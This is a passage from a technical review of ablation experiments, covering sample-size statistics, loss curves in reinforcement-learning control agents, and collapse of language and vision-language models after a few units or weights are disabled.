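where $s$ is the standard deviation between agents and $t$ is a multiplier that grows as $n$ shrinks. Five agents that keep 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.90 after an ablation have a mean of 0.60. With the correct multiplier of 2.78, the interval runs from 0.36 to 0.84. The familiar 1.96, which suits large samples, would give 0.43 to 0.77.

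The bootstrap is a common alternative that makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the distribution. The experimenter draws a new sample from the measured scores, with repeats allowed, records its mean, and does this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of those means. If the claim is about training runs in general, each draw has to take a whole agent with all its unit sets, because drawing individual episodes would treat each episode as a separate agent.

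Researchers disagree on how many runs a trustworthy bootstrap interval needs. Agarwal and colleagues found good intervals from about ten runs and overly narrow ones from three. But they pooled 26 games, so ten runs gave them 260 scores, whereas an ablation study of one task would get only ten. In a single-task example, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that accurate bootstrap intervals took about 20 runs and an accurate mean took 30. *Position* (2024), a critique of how the field compares algorithms, puts the number above 100 for each algorithm and task.

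Very small samples can also look more precise than they are. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained every method in their comparison 20 times on eight simulated robot tasks. On average, the interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five, and narrowed only slowly after that. On two tasks, though, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20, because the first three happened to give similar results.

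The number of agents also depends on the size of the loss to be detected. An ablation experiment has the advantage that each agent serves as its own comparison, so the experimenter can calculate the loss within each agent before averaging. For such paired differences, Reveron-Fonseca uses

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,V}{\delta^2}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the difference between pairs and $\delta$ is the true average difference. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In his comparison of agents with and without a memory, a gap of 20 percentage points in success required 3 pairs, a gap of 10 points 11, and a gap of 5 points 43. With the yes-or-no verdict, the 10-point gap required 93.

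*What Broke & Why* (2026) warns against using the spread between evaluation episodes to calculate the sample size for a claim about training runs. With a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, its unpaired comparisons needed 16 runs per group to detect a difference of 5 points and about 99 to detect a difference of 2 points.

Testing many units separately also produces false positives. If an experimenter tests 100 units that have no effect, about five will appear significant at the 5% level by chance. Fakhar and Hilgetag divided the 5% threshold by the number of tests, a standard remedy called the Bonferroni correction. This makes false positives rarer but small real effects harder to detect.

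### What return hides

Even when return is measured precisely, quite different failures may produce similar values. Meyes and colleagues describe two ablations in a task where the agent has to swing a hanging pole upright and then balance it. Both reduced the return to about half that of the intact network. After one ablation, the agent held the pole up briefly, dropped it, and tried to swing it up again. After the other, the agent dropped the pole and it spun at high speed until the episode ended. Recording when the pole first came up and how long it stayed there would have distinguished the two cases without examining the network's internals.

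Average return can also fail to distinguish a slow agent from an unreliable one. In Reveron-Fonseca's task, picking up the ball at step $t$ earns $1 - 0.9t/32$, and failing earns nothing. An agent that always succeeds at step 24 has an average return of 0.325. An agent that succeeds at step 4 in about 37% of episodes, and fails in the rest, has almost the same average. The success rate distinguishes these agents, but it would not change if an ablation only made a reliable agent take a longer path. Reporting the success rate and the number of steps in successful episodes shows whether an ablation made the agent less reliable, slower, or both.

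Safety should be measured separately unless the reward already includes it. Tomilin and colleagues record a cost, separate from the reward, whenever an agent enters a hazard. In one episode of a navigation task, an agent trained only for reward cut straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while an agent trained to limit its cost went around most of them and reached 31. Their returns are almost equal, so an ablation that destroyed only the second agent's avoidance of hazards might leave its return unchanged or even raise it. Results from pruned robot policies also show why unsafe episodes need to be counted separately.

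## How return falls in three control tasks

In 2020, Meyes and colleagues used their sliding-window scan to measure how much return small control agents lost as they disabled a growing share of one layer, from 5 to 90%, always leaving the other layer intact. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018) had already reported disabling groups of units in an agent trained by deep reinforcement learning, with five separate training runs, although Meyes and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, they were the first to use ablation to interpret such agents. The 2018 experiments disabled only one group at a time, so they don't show how the loss grows with the amount of damage.

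### The tasks and the training

In cart-pole balance, the pole starts upright and the agent moves the cart to keep it there. In cart-pole swing-up, the pole starts hanging down, so the agent must first swing it up by moving the cart. In pendulum swing-up, the agent turns a pendulum on a fixed pivot until it points upwards, and then holds it there.

Both cart tasks come from Roboschool and the pendulum task from Gym, two collections of simulated environments published by OpenAI. The table lists the standard rewards in these environments and the returns of the intact agents.

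| Task | Reward at each step | Intact return |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole balance | 1 point while the pole stays nearly upright | 1,000 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | Cosine of the pole's angle: 1 upright, −1 hanging down | 886.4 |
| Pendulum swing-up | A penalty for being away from upright, for speed and for effort | −275.87 |

An episode of either cart task lasts up to 1,000 steps, so the balance agent had a perfect score. The swing-up agent could not reach 1,000, because it loses points while the pole is rising.

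Meyes and colleagues trained the agents with deep deterministic policy gradient, an algorithm that trains two networks together: an actor, which turns each observation into an exact action, and a critic, which estimates the return that action will lead to. Training uses the critic to calculate how a small change in the action would change the estimated return, then adjusts the actor's weights to increase that return. Each agent trained for 800,000 steps, equal to 800 full episodes of a cart task. A trained agent needs only the actor to choose its actions, and the ablations damaged only the actor.

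### Six loss curves

With three tasks and two layers, the experiment produced six loss curves, and they look quite different from one another.

| Task | First layer (400 units) | Second layer (300 units) |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | Slow, steady decline | Sharp drop at small severities |
| Pendulum swing-up | Slow, steady decline | Only marginal loss up to a third of the layer |
| Cart-pole balance | Generally no loss up to half the layer | Sharp drop at small severities |

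The balance agent can usually lose 200 units from its first layer and still earn its full return, but even small ablations of its second layer reduce the return sharply. The pendulum agent tolerates damage to the second layer much better than the two cart agents, and can lose 100 of its 300 units there with little drop in return. Only the cart-pole swing-up agent loses return from modest damage to either layer. Meyes and colleagues infer that the first layer represents how to swing the pole up and the second how to control the cart, but these results could have other explanations.

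The cart agents are more vulnerable to ablation in the second layer, even though the same percentage removes fewer units there. Ablating 5% removes 15 units from the second layer and 20 from the first, so the layer's size does not explain the difference.

For ablations of 30%, Meyes and colleagues plot the result of every window separately. In the first layer, most windows reduced the return on both swing-up tasks, some had little or no effect, and a few increased it. None affected the balance agent. In the second layer, all but two windows severely reduced the return on the two cart tasks. Only a few reduced the pendulum agent's return by a comparable amount, and many did not reduce it at all.

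The description of this test gives the 30% window as 120 units in both layers, but 120 units is 30% of the first layer and 40% of the second, where 30% would be 90 units. If both windows did have 120 units, the second layer was damaged more severely, which explains part of the difference between the layers at this severity. It would not explain the sharp drops at much smaller severities.

### What the average conceals

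Meyes and colleagues summarise their results by writing that return decreases, on average, in proportion to the number of disabled units. As a formula, this means

$$\bar P(s) = 1 - c\,s$$

where $\bar P$ is the average normalised return, $s$ the fraction of the layer disabled, and $c$ a constant. It resembles Lashley's principle of mass action. However, only two of the six curves come close to this description, those for the first layer in the two swing-up tasks. The others stay nearly flat for a long stretch or fall early.

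The average of such curves can be a straight line even if none of the curves is straight. The table shows this with two invented layers. The tolerant layer loses nothing until half its units are disabled, then declines steadily. The fragile layer declines from the start and has no ability left once half its units are disabled.

| Share of the layer disabled | Tolerant layer | Fragile layer | Average |
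|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The average falls in exact proportion to the damage, but neither layer's curve does. At 25% damage, the average is three quarters of the agent's full ability, but the agent keeps either all or half of it, depending on which layer is damaged. The balance agent has one layer of each kind, so averaging its two curves would hide this difference.

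Averaging over windows within one layer can also hide failures. Meyes and colleagues disabled 5% of the first layer at a time in the cart-pole swing-up agent. Of the 29 windows they report, two made the agent fail (units 100 to 119 and units 270 to 289), and almost all the others left the return close to the intact value. If the two failures scored 0 and the other 27 windows scored 1, the average would be 0.93, which would look like mild damage even though each window caused either failure or no damage.

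The average return could decline steadily even if each individual result is all or nothing. This would happen if an agent failed whenever it lost all of either of those two blocks and was otherwise unharmed. Larger windows are more likely to cover all of one block, so the average would fall smoothly as the windows grew. The table assumes a scan of all 400 units in steps of ten.

| Share of the layer disabled | Windows in a complete scan | Windows that cover a critical block | Average return |
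|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39 | 2 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 37 | 6 | 0.84 |
| 20% | 33 | 14 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 29 | 22 | 0.24 |
| 40% | 25 | 23 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 21 | 21 | 0.00 |

The real agent is certainly more complicated than this invented example. The average return probably falls faster in the example than in the real agent, where Meyes and colleagues describe the fall as slow. Two critical blocks also can't explain why some ablations improved the return. But the example agrees with their finding that most windows, but not all, did harm at 30%. The distributions of returns they plot at each severity are therefore more informative than their statement about the average.

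### Limits of the experiment

Meyes and colleagues trained only one agent per task, so a difference between two tasks may be due to the training runs rather than the tasks themselves. Comparing the two layers of one agent avoids this problem, but the result applies only to that agent.

All three agents also share one architecture and one training algorithm. Their tasks are small, with only a few numbers as input, and may need far fewer than each agent's 700 hidden units. An agent with the same number of units and a harder task might have fewer spare units.

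It is also unclear how many episodes each score is based on, though the description suggests one per window. In the standard pendulum environment, the starting angle is random, so a damaged agent that starts near the top can outscore an intact one that starts at the bottom. Meyes and colleagues describe the intact returns as "maximum" episode returns. If that means the best of several episodes, the baseline is too high and the drop in return is exaggerated.

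The uncertainty about the floor matters more in the swing-up tasks than in the balance task. Suppose the floor is the lowest return that the environment allows. In cart-pole swing-up that is −1,000, for a pole that hangs down for the whole episode. A pole that spins at high speed spends about as much time up as down, so its return is close to 0, and its normalised return is

$$\frac{0 + 1000}{886.4 + 1000} \approx 0.53$$

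The damaged agent whose pole kept spinning until the end of the episode still earned about half the intact agent's return, so a drop to half could mean that an agent had lost control of the pole.

The pendulum has the same problem. Its standard episode lasts 200 steps and the penalty is at most about 16.3 per step, so the lowest possible return is about −3,255. If the pendulum hangs still throughout, the return is about −1,974, or 0.43 after normalisation, even though the agent has done nothing useful. In the balance task, an agent that drops the pole at once scores close to zero, so it hardly matters which of these floors is used. A normalised return of 0.5 can therefore mean that the agent balanced the pole for half the episode in one task, but that it failed completely in another.

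### Later severity scans

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the same tasks and networks. Few later studies measure performance over a similar range of damage levels. The closest ones disabled random units instead of neighbouring ones, and their agents had a recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next.

In *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, the experimenters disabled between 5 and 125 recurrent units, adding five at a time. They repeated this with 50 random selections for each agent and each type of unit, so that a few very important units could not determine the result. The types included ramping cells, whose activity rises or falls steadily over time, and time cells, which are active at particular moments. When the experimenters ran out of units of the chosen type, they continued with others, so the return after that point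 does not reflect the chosen type alone. In an agent with 40 time cells, for example, 85 of the 125 disabled units would be of other types.

They also disabled units in two ways. Lesioning set both a unit's output and its stored memory to zero. For silencing, they let the network process the observation normally and copied the layer's activity before switching units off, which presumably protects the memory from the damage. The networks of Meyes and colleagues have no memory, so disabling a unit on one step can affect later steps only through the agent's actions.

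In *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots*, the experimenters disabled random recurrent units in a walking agent, eight at a time, until all 128 were disabled, and ran 400 trials at each step. Rare failures are much easier to find with that many random sets than with 29 windows. The experimenters also pushed the robot sideways during these trials, so the scores reflect its ability to recover from a push as well as its ability to walk.

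In *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration*, four agents also performed worse as the experimenters silenced more of the units that represented the policy, or more of those that represented the expected future reward. The differences between severities of silencing were statistically significant (P < 0.01 and P < 0.001). The test compared average performance between severities, so these results are compatible with either a steady decline or a sudden one.

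Some experiments disable weights instead of units. *Coprocessor Actor Critic* (2024) uses damaged agents as stand-ins for patients with brain injuries to test methods of brain stimulation. The experimenters set random weights between two hidden layers to zero, from none to all of them, and averaged the results over all severities. Averaging is reasonable for comparing treatments, but the results don't show how performance falls as more weights are disabled.

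The closest experiments from 2025 and 2026 each differ from the 2020 one in an important way. In *Parameter Stress Analysis in Reinforcement Learning*, ul Abdeen and Jin (2025) tested agents that control three simulated walking or running bodies. The agents' networks had hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. ul Abdeen and Jin set to zero every weight whose absolute value was below a threshold, raised the threshold in equal steps, and recorded the change in return. They found that return fell heavily at every threshold and concluded that removing small weights does significant damage.

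But the threshold is a poor measure of severity. Most weights in these networks are small, so even a low threshold removes most of them. For example, if the largest weight is 1.0 and 90% of weights are below 0.1, a threshold of 0.1 removes 90% of them. A large drop in return at that threshold may be due to the number of weights removed, not their size. Plotting return against the fraction of weights removed, alongside a control that removes the same number of randomly chosen weights, would separate the two explanations.

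Mallik and Ching (2025), in *Episodically adapted network-based controllers*, did vary the fraction of disabled units, from 10 to 90%, and again found a large difference between tasks. Their controller could still move a point to a target with 80% of its units disabled, but it could keep a pendulum upright on a cart only with up to 20% disabled. The units were disabled during learning and the controller kept learning afterwards, so these figures show how much damage it can compensate for, which is probably more than a finished agent could tolerate without further training. Each result also records only success or failure, so a controller that barely succeeds counts the same as one whose performance is unaffected.

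*Towards self-organized control* (2021) describes an earlier cart-pole controller, a grid of cells that restores its pattern after damage without further training. When damaged about every second step, it scored lower than without damage but still kept the pole up for several hundred steps. This test measures how well the grid recovers between rounds of damage, whereas an ablation lasts for the whole episode.

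Other experiments test agents at a single severity. *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* disabled groups of ten units and gave each damaged agent 4,000 trials. The groups can be compared because they are the same size, but testing one severity gives only one point on a loss curve.

Norton's 2026 Atari experiments include several training runs, but only extreme ablations. He disabled all the active units in one layer of six agents that played Pong, and every agent fell to −21, the lowest possible score and the level of random play. Three of the agents used only 5, 7 and 11 of the layer's 64 units, and their image-processing layers had kept their random initial weights throughout training. The agent with five active units had scored 14.1 before the ablation, so disabling 8% of the layer eliminated its ability to play. In the other three agents all 64 units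 were active, so the ablation disabled the whole layer. Disabling the active units one by one would show whether these agents fail gradually or all at once.

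## Why some losses are gradual and others sudden

Some of the control agents' loss curves fell steadily, some stayed flat for a long stretch and then fell, and others dropped almost at once. A few simple models of invented agents can produce all these shapes. Most of these invented agents either work (a normalised return of 1) or fail (0). A real network whose curve matches one of the models may still work differently from that model.

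### Units the agent cannot lose

Suppose an agent fails whenever it loses one particular unit, and no other unit matters. If the experimenter disables each unit with probability $f$, the agent still works with probability $1-f$. The average normalised return over many random draws is therefore

$$\bar P(f) = 1 - f$$

This is a straight line, although no damaged agent ever scores anything between 0 and 1. With $k$ indispensable units, all of them have to survive:

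$$\bar P(f) = (1-f)^k$$

At $f = 0.3$, average performance is 0.34 with three indispensable units and 0.03 with ten, so a handful of them is enough to cause a steep early drop. In a cart agent's second layer, disabling nearly any window of about 30% of the units did severe harm. Seven indispensable units scattered across the layer could explain this, because a random ablation of that size would spare all seven only 8% of the time.

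An agent with 400 units that each supply 1/400 of its return has the same average curve as an agent with one indispensable unit, but its scores vary much less. When the experimenter disables units independently, the standard deviation of the normalised return between draws is

$$\sqrt{f(1-f)} \;\text{ for one indispensable unit,} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}} \;\text{ for } n \text{ equal units}$$

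At 30% severity these are 0.46 and 0.02, so nearly every draw leaves the agent with equal units a return close to 0.70.

### Units that can replace one another

Now suppose that 20 units do the same job, and that the agent works as long as any ten of them survive. The chance that it works is the chance of losing at most ten:

$$\bar P(f) = \sum_{j=0}^{10} \binom{20}{j} f^j (1-f)^{20-j}$$

The table compares this with agents that depend on indispensable units.

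| Share of units disabled | One indispensable unit | Three indispensable units | Ten indispensable units | Any 10 of 20 suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 35% | 100% |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 3% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.1% | 59% |
| 70% | 30% | 3% | 0% | 5% |

With the interchangeable units, performance has a threshold. It barely drops up to 30% severity, then falls from near-certain success to near-certain failure. The fall is sharper in larger groups. As severity rises from 45 to 55%, the agent's chance of working falls from 75 to 41% if it needs 10 of 20 units, but from 93 to 9% if it needs 100 of 200.

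The remaining slope comes only from chance differences in how many units each draw removes. If the 20 units make up the whole layer, the agent always works with 10 disabled and always fails with 11. In a real layer of interchangeable units, disabling different sets of the same size should therefore have about the same effect.

When a few units can substitute for one another, random and targeted damage have very different effects. Suppose the agent succeeds as long as any one of four units still works. If a random fraction $f$ of the layer is disabled, the agent fails with probability $f^4$, which is only 6% when half the layer is disabled. But an experimenter who knows which four units matter can make the agent fail by disabling only those.

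### Small errors over a long episode

In the models so far, the choice of disabled units settles at once whether the agent works. An agent that acts over many steps can also fail because the damage makes a serious error slightly more likely at each step. If each step carries a probability $p$ of an error from which the agent can't recover, the chance of completing $T$ steps is

$$(1-p)^T$$

The table shows the result for 1,000 steps, and the average return if the agent earns one point per step until the error.

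| Chance of a fatal error per step | Episodes completed | Average return, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.05% | 61% | 79% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 63% |
| 0.2% | 14% | 43% |
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 20% |

The success rate falls much faster than the return, so the same ablation experiment can show a sudden loss on one score and a gradual loss on the other. The success rate also falls more when episodes are longer. With a 0.1% chance of a fatal error per step, 90% of 100-step episodes succeed, compared with 37% of 1,000-step episodes.

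Errors that accumulate in a closed loop can also produce success rates similar to those caused by losing indispensable units. If the chance of an error at each step rises by 0.05 percentage points for every 10% of a layer disabled, the success rate is 61% with 10% disabled and 37% with 20% disabled. With five indispensable units, the rates would be 59% and 33%. Running the same damaged agent repeatedly would distinguish the two explanations, because an agent that has lost an indispensable unit fails in every episode, while one with a higher chance of error fails in only some.

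The assumption of a constant error chance is often too optimistic. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied what happens when an agent learns by copying an expert's actions. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the copy chooses a different action from the expert, measured in the states the expert visits. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the total cost $J$ over $T$ steps satisfies

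$$J(\text{copy}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon$$

Roughly, the square appears because the copy can make its first mistake at any of $T$ steps, and that mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that after a mistake the copy may face situations that never appeared in the expert's demonstrations, so more mistakes follow. With $\epsilon = 0.1\%$, an agent that earns nothing after its first mistake loses on average 4.9 points out of 100 in a 100-step episode. Doubling the episode's length nearly quadruples the average loss, to 18.8 points out of 200.

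The quadratic growth is a worst case, but it does occur. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem in which the model makes an error 1% of the time when it sees the correct previous output. According to their formula, it makes about 29 mistakes in 100 predictions, instead of one, when it has to rely on its own previous outputs. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions, no learning algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it can interact with the task while learning.

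Recovery makes a large difference. If the expert could take over after any mistake and limit the extra cost to $u$, then the copy's extra cost is at most

$$u\,T\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the states that the copy itself visits. With $T = 1{,}000$, $\epsilon = 0.1\%$ and $u = 5$, this is at most 5 points. If a single mistake can ruin the whole episode, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the growth is quadratic again.

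In an ablation experiment, an experimenter can treat the intact agent as the expert and the damaged agent as the copy, then count how often they choose different actions in the same states. The bounds limit how large the loss can be, but they don't predict its actual size. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has usually learned from many of its own mistakes during training, so it may recover from errors better than one that has only copied an expert. However, disabling units may also damage this ability.

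Counting the actions that differ works only if the agent chooses from a short list. The cart agents choose an exact force, and after an ablation almost every push will differ slightly from the intact agent's, so the size of the error matters. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs tasks in which such errors grow exponentially with episode length. In one of its lower bounds, each additional step multiplies the error by 17/16 until it reaches a cap. Without the cap, 100 more steps would multiply it by about 430.

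A simplified pole shows how this can turn a gradual loss of control into a sudden loss of return. Suppose the pole's lean $x$ grows by 5% per step on its own, while the intact agent's pushes remove 20% of it. Each unit supplies an equal share of the correction, so disabling a fraction $f$ weakens it in proportion:

$$x_{t+1} = \left[1.05 - 0.20\,(1-f)\right] x_t$$

With 70% of the units disabled, the factor in brackets is 0.99, and a lean of 1 degree shrinks to 0.05 degrees after 300 steps. With 80% disabled, the factor is 1.01, and the same lean grows to about 20 degrees. The pole stays up if less than 75% of the units are disabled and falls if more are. No unit in this agent is indispensable, but each disabled unit weakens the correction even while the pole stays up, so a flat curve followed by a collapse doesn't prove that the agent has spare units.

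### A few units that ruin a language model

The sharpest drops come from language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the preceding text. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 language models for the smallest group of units whose loss would ruin predictions. They measured the damage by perplexity, which depends on the probability $P$ that the model assigned to each token $x_t$ that actually came next:

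$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/5 has a perplexity of 5. Lower perplexity is better, and 1 is perfect.

Qin and colleagues gave each model a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, added strong random noise to the numbers representing it, and ranked the units by how much their activations changed on average over 100 repetitions. They then set the top-ranked unit to zero, then the top two, and so on, until perplexity on the passage had risen at least tenfold. They tested the damaged model on other texts. The table shows some of their results on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

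| Model | Units disabled | Perplexity when intact | Perplexity after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.36 | 807 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

Llama-3.3-70B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so giving each the same probability would produce a perplexity of about 128,000. The damaged model's perplexity was about 30 times higher, which means it assigned high probabilities to wrong tokens.

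"Collapse" covers very different amounts of damage in Qin and colleagues' results. The perplexity increase of up to 20 orders of magnitude, which their summary mentions together with a 72-billion-parameter model, occurred in Gemma-7B. Perplexity rose about 2,200-fold in Qwen2.5-72B and only 14-fold in Qwen2.5-32B. When they required a hundredfold rise, the search disabled 1,000 units in Qwen2.5-32B without reaching it.

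In two of the smaller models, Qin and colleagues disabled every possible combination of the four units they had found.

| Units disabled | Perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1.59 million | 387,000 |

The results look more like those of the invented agent with four substitutes, in which any one surviving unit is enough to prevent failure. Qin and colleagues suggest instead that these units form a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends on the others. But if each unit needed the other three, losing any one of them should have been enough to cause a collapse.

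### Why this is a worst case

Qin and colleagues searched for units whose removal does damage and stopped once they had found enough. Random ablation of up to 1,000 units in three of the largest models raised perplexity only gradually. A small group of units that can substitute for one another would produce this result, because if a random draw disables one unit in a thousand, the chance that it includes a particular set of four is one in a trillion.

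Random damage was sometimes severe, however. In Llama-3.2-1B, Qin and colleagues disabled 1,000 random units in the part of each feed-forward block that widens the representation. Over 100 random selections, perplexity averaged 113 with a standard deviation of 191, compared with 17.9 for the intact model. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so a standard deviation this large means some selections did far more damage than most.

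How the units are ranked also matters. Ranking them by the size of their activations, or by how strongly perplexity responds to small changes in them, led to much smaller losses with up to 1,000 units disabled. An experimenter who tried only those rankings would have concluded that the models were robust.

Part of the collapse may come from setting the activations to zero. With the seven units of Llama-3.3-70B at half their normal activation, perplexity rose only from 5.54 to 6.09. At 30% of normal it was 2,194, and at zero it was 3.85 million. Reversing the sign of the activations raised it only to 25.8. This suggests that the model relies mainly on these activations being large, perhaps because their sign doesn't affect its normalisation layers, whereas removing them would cause those layers to inflate all the other values. Qin and colleagues reject normalisation as the cause because removing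 a smaller model's normalisation layers one at a time did not prevent the collapse, but each removal left the other normalisation layers in place.

Holding the units at their average activation (mean ablation) might have been far less harmful. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) describes earlier research that found very large activations that stay constant regardless of the input. Mean ablation would barely change such units. Repeating the search with mean ablation would show how much of the collapse comes from lost information.

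Perplexity can also overstate the loss of ability. Subramanian and colleagues set two weights to zero in each of two models, then tested the models on four-option multiple-choice science questions, where guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Perplexity, before and after | Correct answers, before and after | Ability that remains above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% | 6% |
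| OLMo-7B | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% | 73% |

The two models had similar perplexities after the ablation, but the larger one kept most of its ability to choose the right answer, while the smaller one lost nearly all of it. Subramanian and colleagues note that a model's ability to choose the likeliest of four given answers can survive damage that would ruin its own writing. Qin and colleagues tested writing, and three of their largest models scored zero on all seven benchmarks after ablation. Two of the three answered simple questions with strings of backslashes. However, the scoring was strict. One multiple-choice test counted an answer only if it used an exact phrase, so a model could score zero without having lost all its knowledge.

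The WikiText-103 test differs from an agent's task mainly because it has no closed loop. The model receives the correct preceding text before each prediction, so its errors never affect its later inputs. Compounding errors therefore can't explain the jump in perplexity. They might increase the performance loss in an agent with similar units, but these experiments did not measure return, and a severity curve for random damage would still require running a damaged agent in its task. Pruned robot policies provide more direct evidence.

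Other experiments confirm that removing a tiny part of a language model can cause severe damage, though not in every model tested. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that removing a single weight could raise perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce accuracy to guessing. Subramanian and colleagues confirmed severe damage in five models after removing between one and six weights that Yu and colleagues had identified. They then zeroed the two largest weights in five other models and found no measurable effect. Two of those models were Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, in which Qin and colleagues found that all four critical units had to be removed to cause severe damage. Subramanian and colleagues may therefore have zeroed too few weights, or the wrong ones. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* similarly reports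 that a very small number of experts play a pivotal role in models that divide their layers into many sub-networks, called experts, and use only some of them for each token.

### Collapse in models that describe images

Vision-language models combine a language model with components that process images. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) disabled units in ranked order while two such models described photographs. In LLaVA-1.5-7b, disabling four units in the language model's feed-forward blocks raised perplexity several thousandfold. The same four units caused the collapse for all ten kinds of object in the photographs. Disabling four randomly chosen units had a negligible effect.

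How sudden the loss appears depends on how performance is measured. Lu and colleagues also used the CLIP score, which measures how well a description matches its image. When they disabled units in a different part of LLaVA's feed-forward blocks, this score fell gradually from 31 to 21 over the first four units, while perplexity stayed stable. With the fifth, perplexity jumped and the model produced no text. They treat a CLIP score below 22 as chance level, so the descriptions already matched the images no better than chance before perplexity jumped.

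Their definition of collapse also favours sudden changes because it requires perplexity to rise at least tenfold from one step of the search to the next. A model whose perplexity rose ninefold at every step would never count as collapsed. Lu and colleagues attribute the jump to errors that accumulate as the model reads its own output. Such errors may contribute, but Qin and colleagues found similar jumps when the model received the correct text throughout.

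InstructBLIP, the other model, seemed far more robust. Making it collapse required disabling between 1,000 and 14,400 units, depending on the object and the part of the feed-forward blocks. But Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's units by activation alone and InstructBLIP's by activation multiplied by a gradient, which measures how strongly the model's error responds to a small change in the unit. InstructBLIP may therefore have a small group of critical units that this ranking did not place at the top. Applying both rankings to both models would show whether the difference comes from the models or from the ranking methods.

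## Removals that cost nothing or improve the score

Meyes and colleagues could usually disable half the first layer of their balance agent without reducing its return, and they found a few windows of units whose removal raised the return of their swing-up agents. Such results have several common explanations. The measured score may be high by chance, the disabled units may have no effect on the task, other units may make up for their loss, or the disabled units may have been making the agent's actions worse. Researchers can distinguish these explanations with further tests, but not from an ablation score alone.

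| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Repeat the ablation on fresh episodes | The gain disappears |
| Unused units | Compare the intact and damaged networks' actions in the same states | No action changes |
| Backup | Disable the suspected substitutes as well | The joint loss is much larger than the separate losses added together |
| Competition | Strengthen the units' activations as well as weakening them | Return falls as the activations grow and rises as they shrink |

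### Gains that come from chance

Suppose that none of 29 ablations changes an agent's true normalised return $P$, and that each measured score $\hat P_i$ has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest of the 29 scores is then, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \hat P_i\right] \approx P + 2.03\,\sigma$$

If the agent's true score is $P = 1$ and measured scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.05$, the best ablation appears to improve the agent by 10% even though no ablation has any effect. With 100 ablations, the highest score is about 2.5 standard deviations above the true value. Averaging each score over more episodes reduces $\sigma$, but Meyes and colleagues seem to have used only one episode per window.

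To check a claimed gain, the experimenter picks the ablation that scored best in the first round, then runs the intact and damaged agents on new episodes from the same starting positions. The gain is estimated only from the differences between these new returns. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, detecting a true gain of 0.05 with 80% probability takes about 283 pairs of episodes. The test may also confirm only part of the gain. If the true effects of the 29 ablations vary as much as the measurement errors do, about half of the best one's apparent advantage should remain.

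The same data can't prove that a removal is harmless. With 283 pairs, the 95% interval extends about 0.035 to either side, so an ablation with a measured loss of zero might still reduce the agent's return by 3%.

Pruning methods that choose units by trial removal have the same problem. *Structured Neuron Pruning in Deep Neural Networks Using Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes a method that temporarily removes units, records whether the network's error stays the same or falls, and uses these results to estimate how safely each unit can be removed. After a fixed number of trials, it permanently prunes the units with the best estimates. Repeated trials make each estimate more reliable, but the best ones still partly reflect luck, so the pruned network needs to be tested on new data.

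### Units that do nothing

A unit whose activation is zero on every step can't affect the agent's actions. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended this idea to units with low activations. They scored unit $i$ in a layer of $H$ units by its average absolute activation, relative to the average for the layer:

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_k(x)|}$$

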